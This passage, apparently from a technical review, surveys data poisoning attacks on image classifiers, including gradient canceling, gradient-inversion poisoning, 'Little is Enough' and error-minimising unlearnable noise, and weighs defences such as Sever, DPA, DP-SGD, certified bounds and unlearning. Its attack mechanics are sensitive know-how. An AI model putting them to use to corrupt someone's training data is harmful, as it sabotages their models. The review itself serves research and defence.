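For convex losses, this restriction does not matter. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied a system in which each user trains a personal model and a penalty ties it to a shared one. They proved that if an attacker can steer the shared model to some target by sending gradients that converge, then some dataset brings the shared model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds. The proof assumes that the step size is constant and that any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model they want.

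Part of the argument resembles gradient canceling. When the shared model settles at the target ρ, the attacker's gradient g must exactly offset the sum of the other users' gradients there. Suppose the penalty is c‖ρ − θ‖², where θ is the attacker's personal model. The penalty's gradient is 2c(ρ − θ), so the attacker needs a personal model of

θ = ρ − g/(2c).

The attacker then supplies data from which the system learns this θ. In linear regression, a single data point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users N, and its label in proportion to N². Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a basic outlier filter could catch such a point. The attacker could instead use about N² points with inputs of ordinary size.

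The proof doesn't cover deep networks, where many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, so a user's preferred model is not well defined. It applies to a linear classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor if the attacker can produce an input with any chosen features. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that generative networks could do this in some applications. When Lu and colleagues later tried to turn poisoned features back into realistic images, the attack lost most of its effect.

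### A new gradient for every step

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether data poisoning can match gradient attacks on neural networks. Their attacker repeats these operations at every training step:

1. Compute the average gradient at the current weights on a separate sample of clean data.
2. Use it to work out a malicious gradient.
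3. Adjust the pixels of some poisoned images until their average gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, clipping the pixels to their allowed range along the way.
4. Add the images to the batch of clean examples that the model is about to train on.

The third operation comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs a private training image from the gradient it produced. Unlike the poisoner, the eavesdropper knows that a solution exists, because a real image produced the gradient.

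The clean gradient at the current weights is g_c, and the average gradient of the poisoned images is g_p. The total gradient is g_t = (1 − λ)g_c + λg_p, where λ is the poisoned share. The attack has three versions.

| Version | Quantity to minimise | Intended effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | cos(g_t, g_c) | Every step increases the clean loss |
| Orthogonal gradient | cos(g_t, g_c)² | Steps leave the clean loss almost unchanged |
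| Little is Enough | ‖g_p − (g_c − zσ)‖² | The poison shifts the average while resembling ordinary gradients |

### Why a perpendicular gradient should stall training

A training step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_t, where g_t is the training gradient. This changes the clean loss by approximately −η g_t · g_c, where g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. If the two gradients are perpendicular, this product is zero, so the weights still move but the clean loss barely changes.

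The approximation ignores curvature, which usually raises the clean loss slightly. Suppose the clean loss is ½(a² + b²) and the weights are at a = 1, b = 0. The clean gradient points along a, so a perpendicular step changes only b. If b becomes 0.1, the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.505.

For g_t · g_c to be zero, the part of g_p that lies along the clean gradient must point in the opposite direction and be 1/ε_d times as long as the clean gradient, or 99 times with 1% poison. Gradient canceling has the same requirement in this direction, but it also requires the total gradient to be zero in every other direction. In the earlier east–west example, canceling needs a poison gradient of exactly (−20, 0), while the orthogonal attack would also work with (−20, 3) or (−20, 50). But the orthogonal attack has to find a new solution at every step, while canceling needs only one.

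### How "Little is Enough" works

The third version adapts an attack on distributed learning that Baruch and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker sends the average honest gradient minus z times σ, where σ is a vector of how much each coordinate of the honest gradients typically varies between examples. If z is small, the result looks like an ordinary gradient, so a server that discards unusual gradients may keep it.

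Bouaziz and colleagues choose the z that shifts the server's final average the most. z has to stay small if the server discards outliers, but with a plain average the shift is λzσ, which keeps growing with z, so the attacker wants the largest possible push. Every entry of σ is positive or zero, so the push increases all the weights together. This version therefore has no built-in stalling effect, and a strong enough push should make training diverge.

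### Results on CIFAR-10

Bouaziz and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights for 50 epochs and ran every setting four times. They first let the attacker send gradients directly. With the attacker controlling only 1% of the gradients, all three versions reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. This happened both with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the average gradient by a step size, and with Adam, which also rescales each weight's step based on the recent size of its gradients.

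Poisoned images were less powerful. With 1% poison and SGD, the gradient ascent and orthogonal gradient attacks slowed training slightly at most. A likely reason is that no valid image had a large enough gradient in the required direction. The Little is Enough attack did far more damage. Three of its four runs diverged, even though every poisoned image had valid pixel values.

Adam did not diverge under the image attacks, because its rescaling prevents one huge gradient from causing a huge step, but training did slow down. Without poison, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after 4 epochs. With 20% poison, it took 17 to 34 epochs, depending on the version, and the best accuracy was 61.2% to 62.5%. Rescaling alone can't explain why Adam withstood the image attacks, since it failed completely when the attacker sent gradients directly. The limits on the gradients that images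 can produce must also have helped.

The ranking of the three versions also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer trained with Adam, Little is Enough only slowed training, while gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient could make the model useless with enough poison.

In one set of tests, the learner used MultiKrum, which averages only gradients close to their neighbours. At 1% poison, MultiKrum kept 92% of the images from the Little is Enough attack and none from the gradient-ascent attack. Getting past MultiKrum didn't guarantee damage, but Little is Enough greatly reduced accuracy at 5% poison.

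### Three nested sets of allowed images

Bouaziz and colleagues also varied the admissible set, using three sets that each contain the next:

- images with any real numbers as pixel values;
- images that an ordinary 8-bit file can store;
- storable images within a distance of 32/255 of a real one.

The attack became weaker as the set of allowed changes became smaller, just as constraints weaken gradient canceling. The definition of the smallest set is puzzling because it uses the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all 3,072 values. Taken literally, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would allow a total change of only 32 brightness levels across the whole image. The intended limit may have been on the largest change to any one value, which would be much less strict.

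### A much stronger attacker

These gradient inversion results are hard to compare with those for gradient canceling, because the attacker can do much more. A gradient-canceling attacker makes the poison once, before training, and has no further access. In gradient inversion, the attacker sees the model's weights at every step and inserts new images into every batch. The attacker doesn't see the clean batch, but has other data from the same distribution.

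Bouaziz and colleagues chose this worst case so that gradient attacks and data poisoning could intervene equally often. They call the threat model impractical for now, and suggest testing attackers who have to estimate the weights or can intervene less often. Their experiment shows that valid images can wreck a neural network's training with a 1% share of the data. It doesn't show whether a fixed set of images could do the same.

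A smaller experiment shows how much timing matters. The researchers trained a network on 1,000 points to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is high. They then added copies of one mislabelled point and took a single training step. When the copies made up 10% of the data, that step reduced accuracy to almost chance level. An attacker who knows the current weights can choose the point that does the most harm at that moment.

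### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Error-minimising noise requires no access during training, but the attacker has to alter the whole training set. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way to protect personal data. Someone posting photographs online could add noise too faint to see, and a model trained on the scraped photographs would be useless.

Most attacks in this field try to make a model's loss large. This one makes the training loss small, by solving

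min over w, min over δ, of the average of ℓ(x + δ, y; w), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where δ is the noise on image x. The protector trains a model for a few steps, adjusts the noise to reduce that model's loss, and alternates until the model makes very few errors on the noisy images. The noise can be different for each image or the same for all the images in a class.

Low loss matters because a classifier's gradient on an example shrinks as the model becomes confident in the correct label. A ten-class model that is guessing gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, which is 0.9 below the target of 1. Once that probability reaches 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and the example barely affects the weights.

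The noise is easier to learn than the picture's content, so a new network learns it first. Suppose a classifier has one weight for content and one for noise, and each example, after multiplication by its label of +1 or −1, has a content value of 1 and a noise value of 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the two weights in the ratio 1 to 5, so a content weight of a gives a margin of a + 25a = 26a. The model is 98% confident once the margin reaches 4, when a is only about 0.15. Without the noise, a would have to reach 4.

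Because its one content feature is perfectly reliable, this small model would still classify clean examples correctly, though with only 54% confidence. Real images have no such feature, and a network needs many gradient steps to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

### Results from 2021

Huang and colleagues added noise to all the CIFAR-10 training images. A ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.77% to 19.93% when each image had its own noise, and from 94.95% to 16.42% when all images in a class shared one noise pattern. The noise also worked on other architectures, although a VGG-11 kept 29% accuracy when each image had its own noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, noise with one pattern per class reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

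The protection largely disappears if some of the data stay clean. With noise on 80% of the images, the model reached 86.85%, slightly better than the 84.30% it reached on the clean 20% alone. The noisy images helped little and did no harm because their gradients are small. If g_p is close to zero, the total gradient is close to (1 − λ)g_c, which points in the same direction as the clean gradient but is shorter. Error-minimising noise would therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who can only add three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones.

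The noise can still protect a person if all their images contain it. In a face-recognition test, Huang and colleagues added noise to every training photograph of 50 people and left the photographs of 10,525 others clean. The model recognised the 50 people in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for the others. But it could judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from everyone else.

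Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to increase its loss, also weakens the protection because it restores the gradient that the noise had removed. Huang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79%. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposed noise that minimises the loss after such alterations.

### Pre-trained models ignore much of the noise

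The noise works best on a network that starts from random weights. Lu and colleagues tested it in their two frozen-extractor setups and compared the results with those for pre-trained networks whose weights could all change. Their figures for training from scratch come from the 2021 study. All entries are accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Starting point | Fine-tuning, ResNet-18 | Transfer, ResNet-50 |
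|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 74.84 | 75.53 |
| Pre-trained, all weights trainable | 26.43 | 29.04 |
| Pre-trained, extractor frozen | 7.55 | 7.88 |

A frozen extractor can't learn to detect the noise, so if its existing features barely respond to it, the classifier has to rely on the content of the images. The noise had little effect here even though the attacker had optimised it for the frozen extractor and altered every image.

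Later work by Wang, Ni and colleagues, *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), supports this explanation. They froze different parts of a pre-trained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 64.93% with the first two of its four blocks frozen and 43.15% with the last two frozen, compared with 18.47% when training from scratch. They argue that the early layers of a pre-trained network filter out patterns that don't resemble natural images.

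Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, measured how far the weights move during training. When the noise is effective, the weights of a randomly initialised network barely move, as expected if the gradient vanishes. The weights of a pre-trained network move about as much as they would on clean data, and its test accuracy rises along with its training accuracy. With all its weights trainable, a pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% on noisy CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.10% on clean ones. The middle row of the table above shows that this weakness against pre-trained networks had already been found in 2024, although Li and colleagues present it as newly discovered.

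### Unlearnable data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call such data "unlearnable examples", whichever method produces them, and several newer methods no longer rely on low loss alone. Li and colleagues designed one called BAIT for pre-trained models. It trains each class's noise to override the content of the image, so a model shown a cat with the "ship" noise should answer "ship". BAIT held the pre-trained ResNet-18 to 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and to 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where clean training gives 55.73%. JPEG compression removed most of the protection, but only at a quality setting low enough to visibly damage the pictures.

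Some newer unlearnable examples also do harm when mixed with clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 69.68% accuracy after training on a mixture of clean and unlearnable images, compared with 91.16% after training on the clean half alone. Examples with almost no gradient could not have caused that drop, so these must mislead the model.

The goal has broadened too. *TextCloak* (2026) applies the idea to text that someone might use to fine-tune a language model without permission. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective techniques, also covers methods that make image generators produce poor pictures or fail to learn a person's likeness.

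### When and where the gradient vanishes

According to *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), a model learns nothing from an example if its weights move along a contour line of the loss or move too little to change the loss. The orthogonal attack is designed to move the weights along a contour line of the clean loss, while error-minimising noise keeps the movement small. Gradient canceling also stops the movement, but only at the chosen target weights.

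| | Gradient canceling | Orthogonal gradient inversion | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes zero | The total gradient of clean and poisoned data | The part of the total gradient along the clean gradient | The gradient of each altered example |
| Where | At the target weights | At the current weights, wherever they are | At weights that already fit the noise |
| When | If training reaches the target | At every step | Soon after training starts |
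| Size of the poison's gradient at small budgets | Many times the clean gradient | Many times the clean gradient | Close to zero |

The table describes what happens when each method succeeds exactly, which none of the three does reliably on a neural network. It leaves out gradient ascent and Little is Enough because neither is designed to make a gradient vanish.

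## Which defences work, and what must the attacker know?

None of the four defences that Lu and colleagues tested on MNIST recovered even half of the accuracy lost to gradient canceling. But if defenders know which examples are poisoned, a little further training on clean data repairs most of the damage. The attacker must know the victim's architecture, clean data and training procedure, and a wrong guess can make the poison much less effective.

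### Removing examples with unusual gradients

Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, looks for training examples whose gradients stand out. The defender takes these steps:

1. Train a model on the mixed data.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the squared length of its gradient along that direction.
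5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain.

In the MNIST tests, Sever removed as many examples as the attacker had added. A real defender wouldn't know that number.

Sever should work best against small amounts of poison, which need large gradients to cancel the gradient of the clean data. In the one-weight regression, the ten copies of (4, −9) that move w to −1 each have gradient 20 there, while each of the 100 clean points has gradient −2. The average gradient is zero, so each poison point scores 400 and each clean point scores 4, and removing the ten highest-scoring points removes all the poison. If the attacker instead uses 100 copies of (1, −3), each has gradient 2. Every point then scores 4, so the scores don't separate the poison from the clean data.

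The MNIST results follow the same pattern. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points, without and then with Sever. "Clipped" poison has valid pixel values.

| Model and poison | ε_d = 0.03 | ε_d = 0.1 | ε_d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unclipped | 22.79 → 12.81 | 63.83 → 59.79 | 67.01 → 65.01 |
| Logistic regression, clipped | 11.28 → 9.66 | 26.77 → 25.53 | 28.99 → 27.89 |
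| Fully connected, unclipped | 6.10 → 3.22 | 9.77 → 7.66 | 12.05 → 10.02 |
| Fully connected, clipped | 3.25 → 2.26 | 5.10 → 4.46 | 6.53 → 6.11 |
| Convolutional, unclipped | 9.55 → 5.55 | 20.10 → 16.55 | 23.80 → 21.05 |
| Convolutional, clipped | 5.87 → 4.36 | 12.50 → 11.32 | 13.32 → 12.51 |

Against unclipped poison, Sever recovered 42% to 47% of the lost accuracy at a ratio of 0.03, but only 3% to 17% at a ratio of 1. Clipping made the poison harder to filter out, but in every setting unclipped poison still did more damage after Sever than clipped poison did. In the frozen-extractor tests, however, Sever removed nearly all the damage from unconstrained poison.

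It isn't clear why Sever missed so much of the poison at a ratio of 0.03. One possible reason is that Sever scores examples along a single direction, while the individual poison gradients can spread over many directions.

Lu and colleagues conclude that gradient canceling largely outperforms TGDA and gradient matching even when its poison is clipped and filtered by Sever. This is true in most of their tests, but on the fully connected network at a poisoning ratio of 0.03, the clipped and filtered poison lowered accuracy by 2.26 points, less than the 2.82 points for gradient matching with no defence.

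### Influence functions and augmentation

Another way to choose which examples to remove is to estimate how much each one affects the model's predictions. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to deep learning in 2017, estimate how the loss on a test example z′ depends on a training example z:

−∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

H is the Hessian from the influence attack. The defender finds the poison with the same kind of calculation that the attacker uses in that attack to improve it.

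Removing the most influential examples barely helped. At a ratio of 0.03, it recovered 0.80 points for logistic regression, 0.51 for the fully connected network and 0.98 for the convolutional network. It recovered less at larger ratios. The logistic regression result is surprising because influence estimates are usually most accurate for convex models.

MaxUp makes several randomly altered copies of each training example and trains on the copy with the highest loss. This makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but it leaves all the poison in the training set. At a ratio of 0.03, MaxUp recovered only 0.20, 0.02 and 0.16 points on the same three models.

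### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) limits how many predictions the poison can change. It divides the training data into k separate parts, trains a model on each part, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Each poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose k is 1,200, and for some image 900 models vote "7" and 200 vote "1". A poisoned example can at most turn one "7" vote into a "1" vote, which narrows the lead of 700 by two. So 349 poisoned examples cannot change the prediction, whatever they look like. DPA can compute this kind of guarantee, called a certificate, for every test image.

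The certificates cover only small budgets. A 3% budget on MNIST is more than 1,200 poisoned examples, enough to put one in every part. Lu and colleagues therefore tested DPA at a ratio of 0.008, where it could certify about half of the convolutional network's test predictions. The last two columns below show the clean accuracy minus the accuracy drop they report.

| Model | Parts | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DPA | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, DPA |
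|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 92.35% | 89.97% | 84.10% | 85.76% |
| Fully connected | 1,200 | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
| Fully connected | 3,000 | 98.04% | 92.37% | 95.79% | 91.20% |
| Convolutional | 1,200 | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |
| Convolutional | 3,000 | 99.13% | 93.15% | 96.36% | 91.63% |

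DPA was worth using only for logistic regression. For the convolutional network, splitting the training data into 1,200 parts reduced the attack's damage from 2.77 to 1.66 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.60 points, so the network was more accurate under attack without the defence. With so many parts, each model learns from a few dozen images at most, which hurts the neural networks more than logistic regression.

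These tests may also overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker made the poison without taking them into account. An attacker could do so by, for example, treating a filter's rule as a constraint.

### Limiting each example's gradient

A defender can also keep every example in the training set but limit how much each one can change the model. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* proposed this in 2020. It uses DP-SGD, a training algorithm designed for privacy, which shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and then adds random noise.

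Clipping limits the long gradients that canceling needs when there are few poison points. If the regression clips every gradient to a length of at most 2, the ten copies of (4, −9) can contribute only 20 in total, while the clean points contribute 100(w − 1). Training settles where these add up to zero, at w = 0.8, far from the attacker's target of −1. But with 100 copies of (1, −3), no gradient at the target is longer than 2, so training still reaches w = −1. As with Sever, the defence gets weaker as the amount of poison grows.

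The researchers tested linear regression and two kinds of neural network on shopping records, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. Targeted attacks that used several poisoned examples needed more of them under DP-SGD.

DP-SGD did little against one strong indiscriminate attack, which the researchers who ran the test call unrealistic. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published that attack in 2017, and gradient canceling refines a later attack by the same three. The result is a discouraging sign for using DP-SGD against gradient canceling, although the 2017 attack works differently. Lu and colleagues did not test DP-SGD themselves.

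Strong privacy settings also reduce accuracy substantially. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* cites a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of only 60% with a strong privacy guarantee, compared with over 99% for ordinary training. The gradient-shaping study found benefits even at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy, which should reduce accuracy less.

Differential privacy's guarantee offers little protection against a 3% attack. Under it, adding one example can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of roughly e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. For 1,000 poisoned examples, the factor becomes e^(1000ε), which at ε = 1 is so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

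The 2026 study also added to DP-SGD a filter that scores each example separately, partly because earlier filters, which look for unusual directions in the data as a whole, fail when less than about 1% of the data is poisoned. The researchers tried to defeat the per-example filter with the gradient-canceling attack that worked only when they inserted gradients directly. They measured how much private information leaked, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would protect accuracy.

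### Proving limits on the damage

Other certified defences keep the training procedure unchanged and calculate how far poison could shift its result. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes a range that must contain the weights after each training step, for any attack within the stated limits.

A simplified version for the regression shows both the idea and its weakness. Suppose the attacker can replace ten of the 100 clean points with any points whose x and y are between −1 and 1. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5. At w = 0, each remaining clean point has a gradient of −1 and each replacement has a gradient between −1 and 1, so the average gradient is between −1 and −0.8. After one step, w is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5.

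For the second step, the calculation combines the lowest possible w with the highest gradient anywhere in the range, and the highest possible w with the lowest gradient. This gives a range of 0.55 to 0.80, while the true range is 0.60 to 0.75. The calculated range is too wide because no single w produces both extremes. The error grows with every step. After six steps the range includes negative weights, which would get every sign wrong, although no allowed poison could push w below about 0.79 by then.

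Sosnin and colleagues, who also worked on the range method, avoid this error by treating all of training as one optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changed that example and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables can't exceed the attacker's budget. Further equations describe every training step and the final test. If a solver finds the best solution, it has found the most damaging poison the budget allows and proved that none is worse.

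This takes an enormous amount of computation, and so far it has given exact answers only for small linear models. The guarantee also applies to only one starting point and one order of the training examples. Both methods cover gradient canceling because they allow for every attack within the limits. However, neither yet offers a practical guarantee for a network like ResNet-18 with a 3% poisoning budget.

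### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer may discover the poison only after training. Retraining without it solves the problem but can take a lot of compute. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less compute, by adjusting the trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the poisoned examples.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on several kinds of poison. The indiscriminate attack was gradient canceling, with no limit on the changes to the images. Each method received the exact list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The table gives a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight runs, for three amounts of poison in a training set of 50,000 images.

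| Model | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Trained further on clean data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Last three layers trained further | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Whole model retrained without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

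The simplest method, further training on the clean data, recovered at least 80% of the lost accuracy within ten passes. Two passes raised the most heavily poisoned model's accuracy from 69.62% to 83.48%. Unlearning therefore works fairly well against this particular attack, despite the paper's title, though it leaves accuracy 1.5 to 2.6 points below that of full retraining.

Further training on clean data should easily undo gradient canceling, because only the poison keeps the weights near the target. Such training usually failed against targeted gradient matching, where the model is already accurate on nearly everything except one test image, so the clean data change it little.

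SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean examples and differ from them on poisoned ones. The paper's text describes SCRUB as failing completely against indiscriminate poisoning, but its results show accuracy rising from 69.62% to 84.15%.

Changing only the last three layers made the model worse. This suggests that much of the damage was in earlier layers. But accuracy was still rising when the computing budget ran out, so these two methods may also have needed more training.

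Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that unlearning doesn't fully undo poisoning because poison moves the weights further than clean examples do, and in directions where the clean data have little effect. They tested the explanation about direction with gradient canceling on a synthetic linear regression, where the clean gradients were nearly perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison. A model can still recover most of its accuracy even then, because weights that the clean data hardly affect also matter little for predictions on similar test data.

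*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that their success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. Its tests covered flipped labels and backdoors.

### Finding the poison first

All these repairs assume that the developer knows which examples are poisoned. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even full retraining can fail if some poisoned examples stay in the dataset, because they can plant the same backdoor again.

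In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) try to trace the poison starting from a single test image that the model gets wrong. They compute every training example's influence on that prediction, then give the image a random label, blur or rotate it, and compute the influence again. They repeat this with different alterations and flag the training examples whose influence falls sharply nearly every time. They then retrain the model without those examples.

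The method reduced the success rate of three attacks to below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the best alternatives did so in only three of the six cases. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images, but removing the flagged images cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, but accuracy on ordinary test images was still 91.0%.

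Li and colleagues did not test gradient canceling. Finding a fifth of the poison would probably help less against it, because the attack depends on the average gradient of all the poisoned examples. If they contribute equally, removing a fifth of them leaves four fifths of the opposing gradient in place.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the architecture to compute any gradients, and the clean data to know which gradient to cancel. The result also depends on how much clean data the victim has. In the regression, the ten copies of (4, −9) give w = −1 if the victim has 100 clean points. With 200 similar clean points, retraining gives w = −0.44, and with 400, w = 0.07, which has the correct sign again.

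The training procedure matters less for convex models, because any optimiser that converges will find the same minimum. Changing the loss still moves that minimum. If the victim adds a penalty of 13w² to the total loss in the regression, the attack produces w = −0.91 instead of −1. For neural networks, the optimiser, the starting weights and any random cropping of the images can affect where training ends.

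Lu and colleagues retrained from the same random seed for every attack, so the eight-run averages in the unlearning study are useful evidence that the damage doesn't depend on one seed. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, ResNet-18's average accuracy was 19.6 points below that of a model retrained without the poison, a larger drop than the 13.73 points Lu and colleagues measured at a ratio of 0.03. The two studies share some authors and used different training setups, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The averages also don't show how much individual runs varied.

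Researchers have tested the attack much less on architectures the attacker didn't plan for. The 2023 experiments tested the poison only on the architecture used to make it, and they didn't test a change of optimiser. The later test with frozen extractors suggests that a wrong guess greatly weakens the attack, since poison made for one extractor did far less damage with another.

In the MNIST tests, the attacker gained little by replacing random clean examples with poisoned ones instead of adding the poisoned ones to the full dataset. This is because a random 97% of a large dataset has nearly the same average gradient as the whole, so the attacker faces almost the same problem either way.

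The attacker also needs time. Making the poison for a ResNet-18 took Pawelczyk and colleagues about a week, compared with half an hour for gradient matching.

Large models remain mostly untested. The largest network that Lu and colleagues attacked and retrained from scratch was a ResNet-34, although their later work included classifiers on a frozen vision transformer and CLIP. Pawelczyk and colleagues used other attacks on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, and list their indiscriminate attack as incompatible with language data. To use canceling on text, an attacker would first need a workaround like the adjustable token probabilities in *Winter Soldier*.
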